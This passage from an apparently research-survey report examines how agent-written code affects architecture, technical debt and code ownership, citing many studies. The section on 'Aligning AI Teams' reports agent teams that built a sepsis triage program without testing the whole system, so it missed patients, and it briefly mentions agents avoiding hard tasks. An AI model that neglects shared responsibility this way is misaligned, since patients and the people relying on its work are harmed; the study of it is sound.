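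Chapados and colleagues ran the same four models in both situations, using SlopCodeBench and tasks in which an agent updates a published Python project to its next release. With only the general reminder, the models changed the projects' average erosion score, initially 0.33, by less than 0.001. On SlopCodeBench, under the same conditions, three of the four ended above 0.4. Part of the difference arises because a few new functions barely move an average over a large body of existing code. Even so, a fleet that joins a mature project, unlike one that starts from nothing, begins with plenty of code that people have already organised.

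New projects also show problems between modules. For *AI-Generated Smells* (2026), Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby had MetaGPT build complete programs from lists of requirements. MetaGPT is a system in which agents play roles such as architect and engineer. The agents divided the code into many files, so the programs looked modular, but the files depended heavily on one another. Zhu and colleagues call this a "Modular Mirage". More detailed requirements did not prevent it, and working programs were as likely to have structural flaws as failing ones. The amount of code predicted structural decay almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence because larger programs tend to have more faults anyway.

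If the finding holds for current agents, they may respect module boundaries that the existing code makes obvious but still be poor at drawing good ones. In the small shop, a fleet could then safely extend the three modules the designers had separated, but might not have separated them well itself.

For *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to build ten larger applications, with a person guiding the work feature by feature. The applications averaged 16,965 lines and scored 91 percent for functional correctness in manual checks. After the researchers removed 1,612 false alarms, 3,193 design issues from SonarQube remained, about 19 per thousand lines. A second tool, CodeScene, found 1,305. The most common issues included duplicated code, long and complicated functions, poor error handling and violations of the underlying framework's conventions.

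Only 133 issues appeared in both tools' lists, so issue totals depend heavily on the tool. Kashif and colleagues also had no human-built versions for comparison. Their results show that agents can produce a large working program with many design faults, but not that people would have produced fewer.

### Architectural choices that nobody reviews

In a new project, the agent often chooses the architecture as well as writing the code. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways this can happen. Different models structure code differently, so the choice of model affects the architecture. When an agent divides a task among helper agents, that division can become the division into modules. An agent that finds no written rules falls back on habits from its training. Project templates and single-prompt generators set the framework, database and login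 system all at once. The way the tool connects to outside services determines how the finished program connects to them.

A development team might discuss each of these decisions for days and record the reasons. An agent makes them in seconds and delivers them with thousands of lines of code. The reviewer sees a working program and may not notice that it contains a decision about the database.

Konrad and colleagues illustrate this by having Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, each from a different prompt. The prompt that asked for answers from a list of common questions produced 141 lines in 2 files. The one that asked for replies in a fixed, machine-readable format produced 472 lines in 4 files, including code to check replies and retry after errors. The one that gave the chatbot three tools, for example to look up an account, produced 827 lines in 6 files, with a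 small database. The researchers ran each prompt once and offer the result as an illustration. The prompts also asked for different abilities, so some of the extra code was necessary. But adding a database was an architectural decision, and the prompt, as they summarise it, does not mention one.

In a fleet, many sessions can make such choices independently. If one session at the shop stores discount codes in the main database and another stores gift cards in a separate file, both features will work. But a third session that has to add refunds for gift cards will find two patterns and no explanation, and it can't tell which one the shop wants because nobody has decided.

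Without a stated architecture, researchers also have only indirect signs of erosion, such as smells and complexity. SlopCodeBench had this limitation because its requirements deliberately left the structure open.

### Supervision and time

Human review might explain the difference, since people oversaw the Java projects but not the SlopCodeBench agents. Reviewers can reject a forbidden dependency or ask for a long function to be split. None of these researchers tested this directly by giving agents the same task with and without review.

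A weaker test compares tools that need different amounts of supervision. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied projects that had started to receive whole pull requests from agents, which developers don't follow edit by edit as they would in an editor like Cursor. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI editors, warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 35 percent. In 117 projects that already used AI editors, warnings rose by 19 percent, which was not statistically significant, and complexity by 43 percent.

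These effects are similar to or smaller than those He and colleagues found for Cursor, so the more autonomous tools did not clearly do more damage. Complexity in the 117 projects had already begun to rise two months before the agents' first pull request, which makes it doubtful that the agents caused all of the increase, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. In both studies, people could still decide what entered the main version of the code, so we can infer little from the comparison about a fleet that merges its own work.

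Larsen and Moghaddam also observed only six months after adoption, whereas signs of decay in the telephone switch built up over years. Smell density was still falling in the sixth month, and they recommend looking again after at least a year. Time cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the erosion score on SlopCodeBench rose within eight checkpoints at most. The number of changes the agents made probably matters more.

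By that standard, the Java study is a mild test. In almost a fifth of the month-to-month comparisons, the project's code had not changed. A project counted as an adopter from its first agent configuration file or co-authored commit, and the study did not measure what share of later changes came from agents. The result is reassuring for a mature project whose developers use agents for part of their work. It is much weaker evidence about a codebase where agents make most of the changes, because a fleet can make more changes in a week than some of these projects had in six months.

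## Technical debt when the next maintainer is an agent

Technical debt is the extra work that a past shortcut adds to later changes. Smell counts and complexity scores describe code, but they don't measure how much extra work it makes for the next programmer. In a fleet, that programmer is usually another agent, and it is not obvious that agents have to do this extra work at all.

### The debt metaphor

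*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on a program for managing short-term securities, introduced the debt metaphor. The development team released code before it knew the best design, and rewrote mature parts many times as it learned more. Cunningham compared releasing such code to borrowing, which speeds up development "so long as it is paid back promptly with a rewrite". Every minute that programmers later spend on the unsuitable code is interest. Later writers added the term "principal" for the work of fixing the code.

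Suppose a programmer at the small shop has one day to make refunds take account of discounts. The orders module already calculates discounts, but in the middle of the checkout code, so the programmer copies the calculation into billing. The refunds are correct, but anyone who changes a discount rule now has to change it in two places and check that the results agree, which takes an extra half hour. Moving the calculation into one shared function would take four hours. The principal is therefore four hours and the interest is half an hour per change, so after eight changes the extra work has taken as long as the repair would have. If nobody ever changes the discount rules, the debt adds no work.

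This debt is deliberate, like Cunningham's. It would be accidental if the programmer had written a second calculation without knowing the first existed. Fleets probably take on a lot of accidental debt, since Carlini's agents often reimplemented features the compiler already had.

Technical debt differs from a defect because code with debt still works. Cunningham noted that customers may find immature code completely acceptable. When billing refunded the list price, customers got the wrong amount, which was a defect. The duplicated calculation gives them the right amount and makes extra work only for developers. Debt also differs from architectural erosion. The duplicate isn't erosion, because it breaks no rule about which module may depend on which. A forbidden dependency in code that nobody ever changes is erosion, but it accrues no interest, since it never makes a change harder.

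### What poor code costs human developers

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) examines how code quality relates to development time in 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases. The study rated each file with Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that drops when a file has problems such as oversized classes or duplicated code. Files scoring 8 or more counted as healthy, and those below 4 as "alert". To estimate how long developers took over each task, the study combined the codebases' histories with records from Jira, a program teams use to track their work.

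Alert files averaged 3.70 reported defects, about 15 times the 0.25 in healthy files. Tasks took 124 percent longer in alert files, and 78 percent longer in files between the two groups, than in healthy files. Task times were also less predictable in alert files, where the longest task took, on average, about nine times as long as the longest in a healthy file.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates Code Health, and the codebases belong to its customers. Only 350 files, about 1 percent, were in the alert group. The defect counts are per file, and files with oversized classes tend to be long, so some of the difference is likely due to length. When one commit changes five files, the method assigns the full time to each file. The study also can't separate cause from effect, and Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that a high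 number of defects may lead to poor code as well as the reverse.

The choice of quality measure matters too. Tornhill and Borg cite Lenarduzzi and colleagues, who found no evidence that SonarQube warnings affect how long developers take to resolve an issue. But their resolution times included time in the queue, which could hide a real effect on the time spent working.

For *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019), 43 developers at six companies reported over seven weeks how much of their working time they had lost to technical debt. They reported losing 23 percent on average, and the most common extra activity was testing. In about a quarter of the cases where they ran into debt, they had to add more. At the shop, a developer who needs the discount calculation for a loyalty offer might make a third copy of it because there is no time to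 merge the first two.

Besker and colleagues recruited companies from their industrial partners, and the developers estimated how long the same work would have taken in better code. In an earlier survey by the same group, practitioners who gave a single estimate put the loss at 36 percent, so the result also depends on how researchers ask. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, and both indicate that poor code takes up a good deal of people's time, but neither gives a reliable figure.

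### Whether messy code slows an agent

An agent incurs interest on technical debt only if it reads the bad code, the code slows it down or misleads it, and rewriting the code takes more work than working around it.

Agents are stateless, so a session that changes a refund function has to read it first, even if another session of the same model wrote it an hour earlier. A person who wrote the function last week may need only to glance at it.

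In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested whether messy code slows agents down. They work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they have an interest in the answer. They built six pairs of repositories. The two repositories in each pair behaved the same, but one had far fewer SonarQube warnings. Agents created three of the pairs by degrading a clean codebase, for example by duplicating logic and merging small functions into larger ones, and the other three by cleaning up a messy codebase. Claude Code then did 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 runs in all, with no information about which version it was working on.

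The agent's work passed about the same share of hidden tests on messier code (92.1 percent) as on cleaner code (91.3 percent). On cleaner code, the agent read 7.1 percent fewer tokens, wrote 8.5 percent fewer, and returned 34 percent less often to files it had already edited. But on individual tasks, it read anywhere from 47 percent fewer to 44 percent more tokens on the cleaner code. Repeated runs of one task on the same code often differed by a factor of two or more.

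The kind of mess seems to matter more than the amount. One task in a Java library involved two functions, each several hundred lines long and mostly a list of separate cases. The cleaner version split them into named helper functions, so the agent could search for the one it needed and read 35 percent fewer tokens. In another repository, the clean-up added helpers around a complicated function without simplifying it, and the agent read 8 percent more. Tasks that spanned several modules benefited most from clean code, with a saving of 10.7 percent.

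The 7 percent saving is hard to compare with the 124 percent in Tornhill and Borg's study. Tornhill and Borg compared the worst 1 percent of files with good ones, while Trivedi and Schmitt varied SonarQube warnings, which had no detectable effect on people in Lenarduzzi and colleagues' study. Trivedi and Schmitt also tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their tasks were separate, so the experiment can't show whether small effects accumulate.

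### Agent-written code as a starting point

For a fleet, it matters more whether agent-written code is harder to build on than human-written code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* tests this with an experimental framework called CodeThread. The framework starts from benchmark tasks in which an agent has to resolve a real issue in an open-source project. It removes the bodies of the functions involved in the task, leaving only their names and parameters, and an agent rewrites the missing code. It keeps the rewritten code only if that code passes the project's existing tests and does not already resolve the issue. The agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the original human ones.

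Four models attempted tasks from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, they resolved fewer issues when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with long changes to professional codebases. It resolved about 45 percent of the issues when it started from human code and about 32 percent when it started from agent code. GPT-5 had a gap of 12.5 points on one benchmark, but that was a difference of only two tasks out of 16. On the other three benchmarks, its results were nearly the same for human and agent code.

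Each model tried each task only once from each starting point, so chance could explain many of the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded from either the human code or the agent-written code but failed from the other. It succeeded from the human code in 64 percent of these cases, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected by chance.

When the agent-written and human functions differed in how they checked input or handled errors, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Differences in complexity or length did not predict which function was the better starting point.

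In the shop, the original refund function might stop with an error when an order number does not exist, while an agent's rewrite returns a refund of zero. Both versions pass the tests because no test uses a nonexistent order number. Later, another agent adds gift card refunds and relies on the error to catch typos. A customer whose order number contains a typo then gets no refund, and no one notices.

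This explanation covers only part of the gap, since only 20.6 percent of the failures on agent-written code could be traced to a difference in behavior. That figure relies on a language model's judgment, though a second model gave similar results. The four models also predate the current generation, and newer ones may preserve behavior better.

### Three changes in a row

CodeThread covers one step, from the first piece of code to the next change. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered three steps with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. They reconstructed 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects, each change with tests that the agents never saw. An agent made the first change, then attempted each later change twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code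 produced by its own earlier changes. Every attempt was a new session, so only the files carried over.

With five coding systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of attempts at the same later task. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. The gap was negative in all ten combinations of system and model, and grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. On the first change, both attempts started from identical code and the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

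Pan and colleagues also used a stricter measure that required the tests for all earlier changes to pass. The gap grew to 14.0 points on this measure, but it depended almost entirely on whether the agent's earlier work had been correct.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs of attempts | Success on the developers' code | Success on the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
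| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9 percent in the middle row is low partly because of how success is measured. To count as successful there, an agent also had to repair an old fault that nobody had mentioned, without seeing the tests that would have revealed it. Success on the new task alone is a fairer comparison, and it was 7.6 percentage points lower when agents inherited faulty code than when they started from the developers' code.

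An agent can repeat mistakes in the code it inherits. In a project that reads lists of code changes, an agent had to let a function accept its input as plain text. It split the text into lines but dropped the line endings, which the rest of the program needed. In the next session, the agent had to add the same ability elsewhere, found its earlier solution and copied the mistake. When it started from the developers' code instead, it copied their correct solution and succeeded.

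Pan and colleagues call these inherited failures the debt that agents leave behind. By Cunningham's definition, most are defects rather than debt, because the code does not do what someone asked for. Debt in the narrower sense, code that works but is harder to change, barely showed up in their data. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. On later tasks that agents solved from both starting points, they used only about 3 percent more tokens when working on their own code.

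A small penalty remains possible even for working code. On the 647 pairs in the last row of the table, agents solved the new task itself 1.4 points less often on their own code, with a confidence interval from 4.0 points less to 1.1 points more. The paper claims to rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but this holds only for the stricter measure and with a few pairs removed.

SWE-Maintain is also an easy setting for a maintainer. The typical project has 1,744 lines of Python in 14 files, and three quarters of the projects have about 5,200 lines or fewer. At about ten tokens per line, an agent could read all of a typical project and still have most of its context window free. The developers' own changes typically touched 17 lines in one file, and every sequence ends after three changes. Interest on technical debt should be highest in large programs where an agent sees only a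 fraction of the code, and after many more than three changes.

These limits may explain why CodeThread found a loss even though its agent-written code had also passed the existing tests. The largest losses came from SWE-Bench Pro, whose issues require changes to about five files and eleven functions on average. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is mostly small fixes, the losses ranged from 1 to 6 points, and the lower part of that range is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results.

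The finding that poor code makes later work harder for human developers applies partly to agents. Agents have to read the code, its faults mislead them, and they use somewhat more tokens when it is messy. These experiments have not shown a large penalty for building on agent-written code that works.

### What happens to merged agent code

Experiments end after a few changes, while real projects keep code for years. Several researchers have therefore followed agents' pull requests after the merge.

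In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests by agents and people for 90 days. Reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones, followed 11.5 percent of human pull requests, 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex, and 14.5 percent of those by Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised. The revert rates of three other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Relative to the size of the change, no agent's pull requests needed more follow-up commits than human ones. Kraishan concludes that "the feared debt has not materialized" on these measures within this period.

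The revert figures are rough. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and counted later commits to that file whose messages looked like reverts. Some of those commits may have undone a different change to the same file. Developers also choose which agent gets which task, so Codex's low rate may mean that it got easier work.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many later commits. Over at least six months, 11.7 percent of commits to agents' files and 16.8 percent of commits to people's files were bug fixes. A larger share of the commits to agents' files added features. Sawada and colleagues warn that a file may change rarely because it is good, because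 developers find it hard to understand and avoid it, or because nobody uses it.

Researchers also disagree about the survival of agents' code, meaning how long it lasts before someone changes it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) list published findings that it lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. To find out why the results differ, they analyzed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways, each combining choices that other researchers had made or could defend.

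Lines of code are hard to track, partly because their numbers change. If a programmer inserts ten lines at the top of a function, every line below gets a new number, and a program that tracks lines by number may record those lines as changed. Researchers also have to decide whether renaming a variable counts as a change, and whether to count lines or whole pull requests. Counting lines gives one 5,000-line pull request as much weight as 100 pull requests of 50 lines each.

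How statistical uncertainty was estimated mattered most for Devin. An analysis that treats every line as independent counts one developer's deletion of a 3,000-line module as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. Under that assumption, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people and agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 of the 22 showed this, no more than when they shuffled the authorship labels at random. Within individual repositories, they found no difference.

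The results were more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code tended to last longer than human code, and almost none of the 88 analyses found the opposite. Earlier evidence from 182 repositories suggested that agents' lines need more corrective changes. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit.

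Survival is a poor measure of debt, even when measured well. Interest is the extra effort that each later change takes, while survival records only how soon a change comes. A tangled refund function that nobody dares to touch can outlast a clean one that developers extend every month. Kraishan, Sawada and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their results are not independent. AIDev covers the early period of coding agents, up to July 2025, and people made most of the later changes to the agents' code. The studies found no sign that this code was a heavy burden on human maintainers in its first months, but they provide little evidence about a fleet that maintains its own code.

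### Whether cheap rewriting makes debt harmless

Technical debt still matters when an agent can rewrite a module in minutes, because agents reduce the interest along with the principal. If they cut the shop's four-hour repair to four minutes, and the extra half hour per change to half a minute, then after eight changes the repair has still saved as much time as it took. A fleet may make that many changes in a day.

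Agents can clean up code when asked. In an experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt, agents removed between 72 and 88 percent of the SonarQube warnings from three open-source codebases while the tests kept passing. They left a handful of the largest and most complicated structures alone.

Agents rarely clean up inherited code without being asked. In the CodeThread experiment, when an agent's version of a function handled input or errors differently from the original, the next agent rewrote the function in only 6.9 percent of cases. These agents had another task and no hint that anything was wrong, so the figure reflects their instructions more than their ability. A fleet with regular clean-up sessions might do much better.

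It is hard to ensure that a rewrite keeps everything the old code did. The first step of CodeThread was a rewrite in which agents filled in missing functions. The existing tests passed, but the new code was often a worse base for the next change, sometimes because it handled errors differently. An agent that rewrites a module would normally see the old code, which should help, but it cannot always tell which details matter, such as how a shop's code rounds tax.

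Repeated rewrites also deepened the understanding of Cunningham's small team, whose members all knew the whole program in outline. A stateless agent in a fleet keeps none of that understanding unless it writes it down. Easy rewriting probably makes most of a module's debt harmless if thorough tests cover the module, but if much of its behavior is recorded nowhere, a rewrite can turn debt that slows developers into defects that reach customers.

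## Code ownership, turnover and responsibility

When nobody has recorded how a module should behave, a human team asks the person who wrote most of it, whom researchers call the owner. Code ownership can mean either the share of a component's changes made by its main contributor or the duty to look after the component. Studies of human teams mostly measure the share and assume that the duty comes with it. That assumption can fail in a fleet, where one model may write every line of a module while nobody has the job of looking after it.

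### Minor contributors in Windows

In *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared ownership with failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted each developer's changes to each binary, a compiled file such as a program or a shared library. They classed developers who made less than 5 percent of a binary's changes as minor contributors and the rest as major contributors. They defined a binary's ownership as the largest share of changes made by any one developer.

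Suppose developers have changed the small shop's billing module 100 times. One made 70 of the changes, another made 20, and five others made two each. Ownership is 70 percent, and the module has two major and five minor contributors.

Wilson's (2011) review, *Don't Touch My Code!*, reprints the paper's main results. These are rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the binaries in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

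| Measure of a binary | Vista failures before release | Vista failures after release | Windows 7 failures before release | Windows 7 failures after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| All contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Largest share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
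| Amount of changed code | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Binaries with more minor contributors failed more often. The number of minor contributors correlated with pre-release failures more strongly than any other measure Microsoft collected. The correlations in the last column are weak because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported post-release failures at the time of the analysis.

Large binaries attract both more contributors and more faults, so the raw correlations prove little. Bird and colleagues therefore controlled for size, complexity and the amount of changed code, and binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures in both versions of Windows. The researchers also predicted failures from the network of who had worked on what, and the predictions became much worse without the minor contributions.

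Their explanation is that minor contributors make more mistakes because they know the code less well. The data are also consistent with causation in the other direction, since a binary that already has problems may bring in people from other teams to help, who then count as minor contributors.

### Attempts to repeat the result

An earlier report, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), found the same link in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, but its strength varied between projects.

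*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) examined files and directories in four Microsoft products (Windows, Office, Office 365 and Exchange), because a team can't split up a Windows binary just to give each part a clear owner. Most files had only one or two contributors per release, so the researchers raised the threshold for a major contributor from 5 to 50 percent of the changes. In every product, files and directories had more bug fixes when the main contributor's share was smaller. The correlations between share and bug fixes ranged from −0.25 to −0.48 for files and from −0.42 to −0.65 for directories. Files in which nobody had made more than half of the changes had, on average, six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner.

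Greiler and colleagues also trained a model to identify faulty directories using only ownership measures. At least three quarters of the directories it picked had a bug, and it found between 53 and 71 percent of the faulty ones. Only 19 percent of the picks were correct for a comparison model that used only the number of edits. That figure is identical for all six releases, for both files and directories, which is odd enough to make the comparison hard to trust.

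Their interviews are more informative than the model. Office discouraged strong ownership, and its engineers said that several people deliberately shared some files, with an expert who heard about and approved each change. They worried about other files that several people were changing without anyone having planned it. Greiler and colleagues call the first case collective ownership and the second non-ownership. Each developer's share of the commits can look the same in both.

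Open-source projects gave weaker results. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) found no significant correlation between ownership measures and bugs in seven Java projects. A second study, *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015), covered seven projects in six programming languages and identified the bug fixes by hand. It found that the number of minor contributors correlated with bugs, at 0.56 to 0.80. But that number was nearly equivalent to the number of developers, because at least half of the developers in each project were only minor contributors. Once the statistical model included the number of developers, lines of code and changes, the ownership measures added little.

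Data from one company contradict Bird and colleagues' findings. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) analyzed nine projects at Brightsquid, which makes secure messaging software for clinics and has had 52 developers work on its projects over the years. The number of major contributors had a significant link with bugs, but neither the number of minor contributors nor the total number of developers had a strong one. In so small a company, a developer who rarely edits a file may still know it well.

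Ownership results also depend on whether researchers count commits or lines. If one developer writes 900 lines of a file in a single commit and a colleague makes nine small corrections in separate commits, the first has 10 percent of the commits and nearly all of the lines. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024), in *Code Ownership*, compared the two methods on 25 releases of seven open-source systems. In a typical file, at most 40 percent of the developers were identified by both methods, and in most of the systems none were. Shares of commits were more strongly linked to defects. By contrast, Rahman and Devanbu (2011), who studied individual lines, found that faulty code was strongly associated with a single developer's work, which fits the old argument that more than one person should look at code.

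Measuring ownership by commits leaves out reviewers, who also examine the code. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) gave each developer a second ownership share based on reviewing a module's changes. If three people reviewed a change, each got a third of the credit. In six releases of Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source systems, between 13 and 58 percent of a module's minor authors were major reviewers. Modules with a high proportion of developers who had both written little and reviewed little tended to have more defects after release, even after controlling for other known factors.

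Code changed by many people tends to have more faults, in most projects but not all. The 5 percent threshold adds little to a count of developers. Even that count may partly reflect the amount of change, since in the telephone switch it did not improve predictions once Eick and colleagues accounted for the size and date of past changes. The review data best support the idea that knowledge matters, because they separate newcomers from people who seldom write the code but often review it.

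### Counting contributors in a fleet

Suppose 200 agent sessions have each made one commit to the shop's billing module. All of them ran the same model, and five developers started 40 sessions each. The module's ownership depends on whether the sessions, the developers or the model count as contributors.

| Counted as a contributor | Number of contributors | Largest share | Minor contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
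| Each session | 200 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Each developer who started sessions | 5 | 20% | 0 |
| The model | 1 | 100% | 0 |

By the first count, billing is about as badly owned as code can be. By the last, it has a perfect owner.

Ownership can't be measured usefully by treating either each session or the model as the contributor. If a module has more than 20 sessions with one commit each, every session made less than 5 percent of the commits and is a minor contributor, so the number of minor contributors equals the number of commits. That number would probably still predict faults, because code that changes a lot has more of them, but a plain commit count would work equally well. If the model is the contributor, every module scores 100 percent, so the measure can't distinguish risky modules from safe ones. If a team used two models, the shares would mostly reflect which one people preferred at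 the time.

Counting the developers who started the sessions is better, because the count varies between modules and refers to people who remain on the team. But a developer can start 40 sessions without reading any of the code they produce. The reviewing share that Thongtanunam and colleagues introduced is a better indicator of whether someone knows the code. If one developer has carefully reviewed 120 of the 200 changes to the billing module and nobody has reviewed any changes to the orders module, only billing has someone who knows it. The prediction for fleets is that modules no person has read will have more faults than other modules with the same number of changes. None of the studies above tested this on agents.

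### Knowledge and turnover

A code owner knows the code, watches it for problems, approves changes to it and answers for it when it fails. Research on human developers, who usually do all four together, uses a developer's share of commits as a proxy for them. A fleet of agents may do some of them well and others not at all.

When only one developer understands a module, that knowledge can be lost if they leave. Greiler and colleagues, who warn against enforcing strong ownership everywhere, note that developers build detailed mental models of code and rarely write them down. If one developer made every change to a module, its ownership figure is ideal until that developer resigns. Rigby and colleagues studied this kind of loss in 2016 in the Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. Abandoned code there passed to experienced insiders who had worked nearby while its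 author was still around.

Developers take longer to change unfamiliar code, especially when its quality is low. In *U Owns the Code That Changes*, Borg, Tornhill and Mones (2023), who all work for CodeScene, analyzed 40 commercial codebases with the Code Health score. In low-quality code, developers who had made less than a tenth of a file's changes took 45 percent longer over changes of a few lines, and 93 percent longer over changes of 20 lines or more. Human owners also forget code they once knew. Borg and colleagues cite Hattori and colleagues, who argue that someone who changed a file many times long ago may know it less well than someone who made a few recent changes.

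A stateless fleet is like a team with complete turnover after every task. The author of each change leaves as soon as it is done, nobody has worked alongside, and the next author doesn't know the code. If the comparison held fully, bad code would hamper agents as much as it hampers human newcomers. It seems to hamper them less, since the agents in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment read only about 7 percent fewer tokens when the code was cleaner. But Trivedi and Schmitt compared milder differences in quality than Borg and colleagues did, so the gap between agents and people is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

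Agents cope because they can reread all or nearly all of the code. A new employee may need months to learn a program of 45,000 lines, the average size of the Java projects that Larsen and Moghaddam followed. At ten tokens per line, the program is 450,000 tokens long, which fits into the largest context windows. But a person learns the program once, while an agent has to read it again in every session. Two hundred sessions that each read the whole program would process 90 million tokens, so in practice each session reads only part of it.

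Rereading the code also recovers only what somebody wrote down. An agent can see that billing rounds the tax on each item, but not that the accountant asked for it. To measure the effect of losing this knowledge, researchers could give an agent the same follow-up change twice, once in the session that wrote the code and once in a new one. Pan and colleagues used a new session every time, so their experiment couldn't measure this effect.

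Fleets therefore resemble a team with turnover in how they lose the reasons behind code, but much less in how they lose knowledge of the code itself. A comment that gives the reason, next to a test that fails when someone changes the rounding, can substitute for an owner's memory. The test is safer because a session that never opens the comment still has to pass it. Fleets also have an advantage when a company withdraws a model, because the model had no private knowledge of the code to lose.

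### Attention to the whole system

A module can have a diligent author even when nobody watches the program as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how this happens in teams of agents. In one task, the agents built a program that reads hospital records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

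No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95 percent of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce cost.

In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues compared this team with a single agent that ran the same model and did the whole job, typically running each setup about 30 times per model. The team's programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For two weaker Claude models it was 5 points or less.

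The researchers call the main cause diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents in a team tended to finish their own modules and treat the rest as another agent's job.

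Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changes to the team. With the safety lead, the manager made one of the eight coding agents responsible for the finished system and let it edit any file. With the safety document, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone before dividing the work. The first column of figures gives the gain over the basic team in the share of cases caught, in percentage points averaged over models. The second gives the gain that remains after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing.

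| Setup | Gain over the basic team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The gain for group chat is not statistically significant. The lead worked mostly by getting an agent to test the whole program and act on the result. The document did not change testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own modules. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams up to the single agent's level. The lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably bring teams up to that level either.

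The evidence has limits. Teams also did worse at a second programming task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of that gap for only one of the five models. All five came from Anthropic. The agents chose whether to test and fix, so the analysis can't fully establish that testing and fixing caused the difference. The experiment also measured a trade-off between safety and cost, not code quality.

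Still, architecture has the same weakness as safety. The rule that the users module may not depend on any other module concerns the whole program, so an agent working on one module can easily leave it to others. This qualifies the lesson from Windows, because giving each module a strong owner may improve the modules but leave the dependencies between them unattended. Agents in an experiment at Cursor likewise avoided hard tasks when no agent had to take them on.

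An agent can watch for erosion if its instructions assign it that job. Unlike a human owner, a stateless agent keeps the job for only one session, so a fleet would need regular sessions with the same assignment, such as running the whole program and checking the dependencies after every 20 merges. An experiment would have to test whether such an architecture lead slows erosion.

### Approving changes

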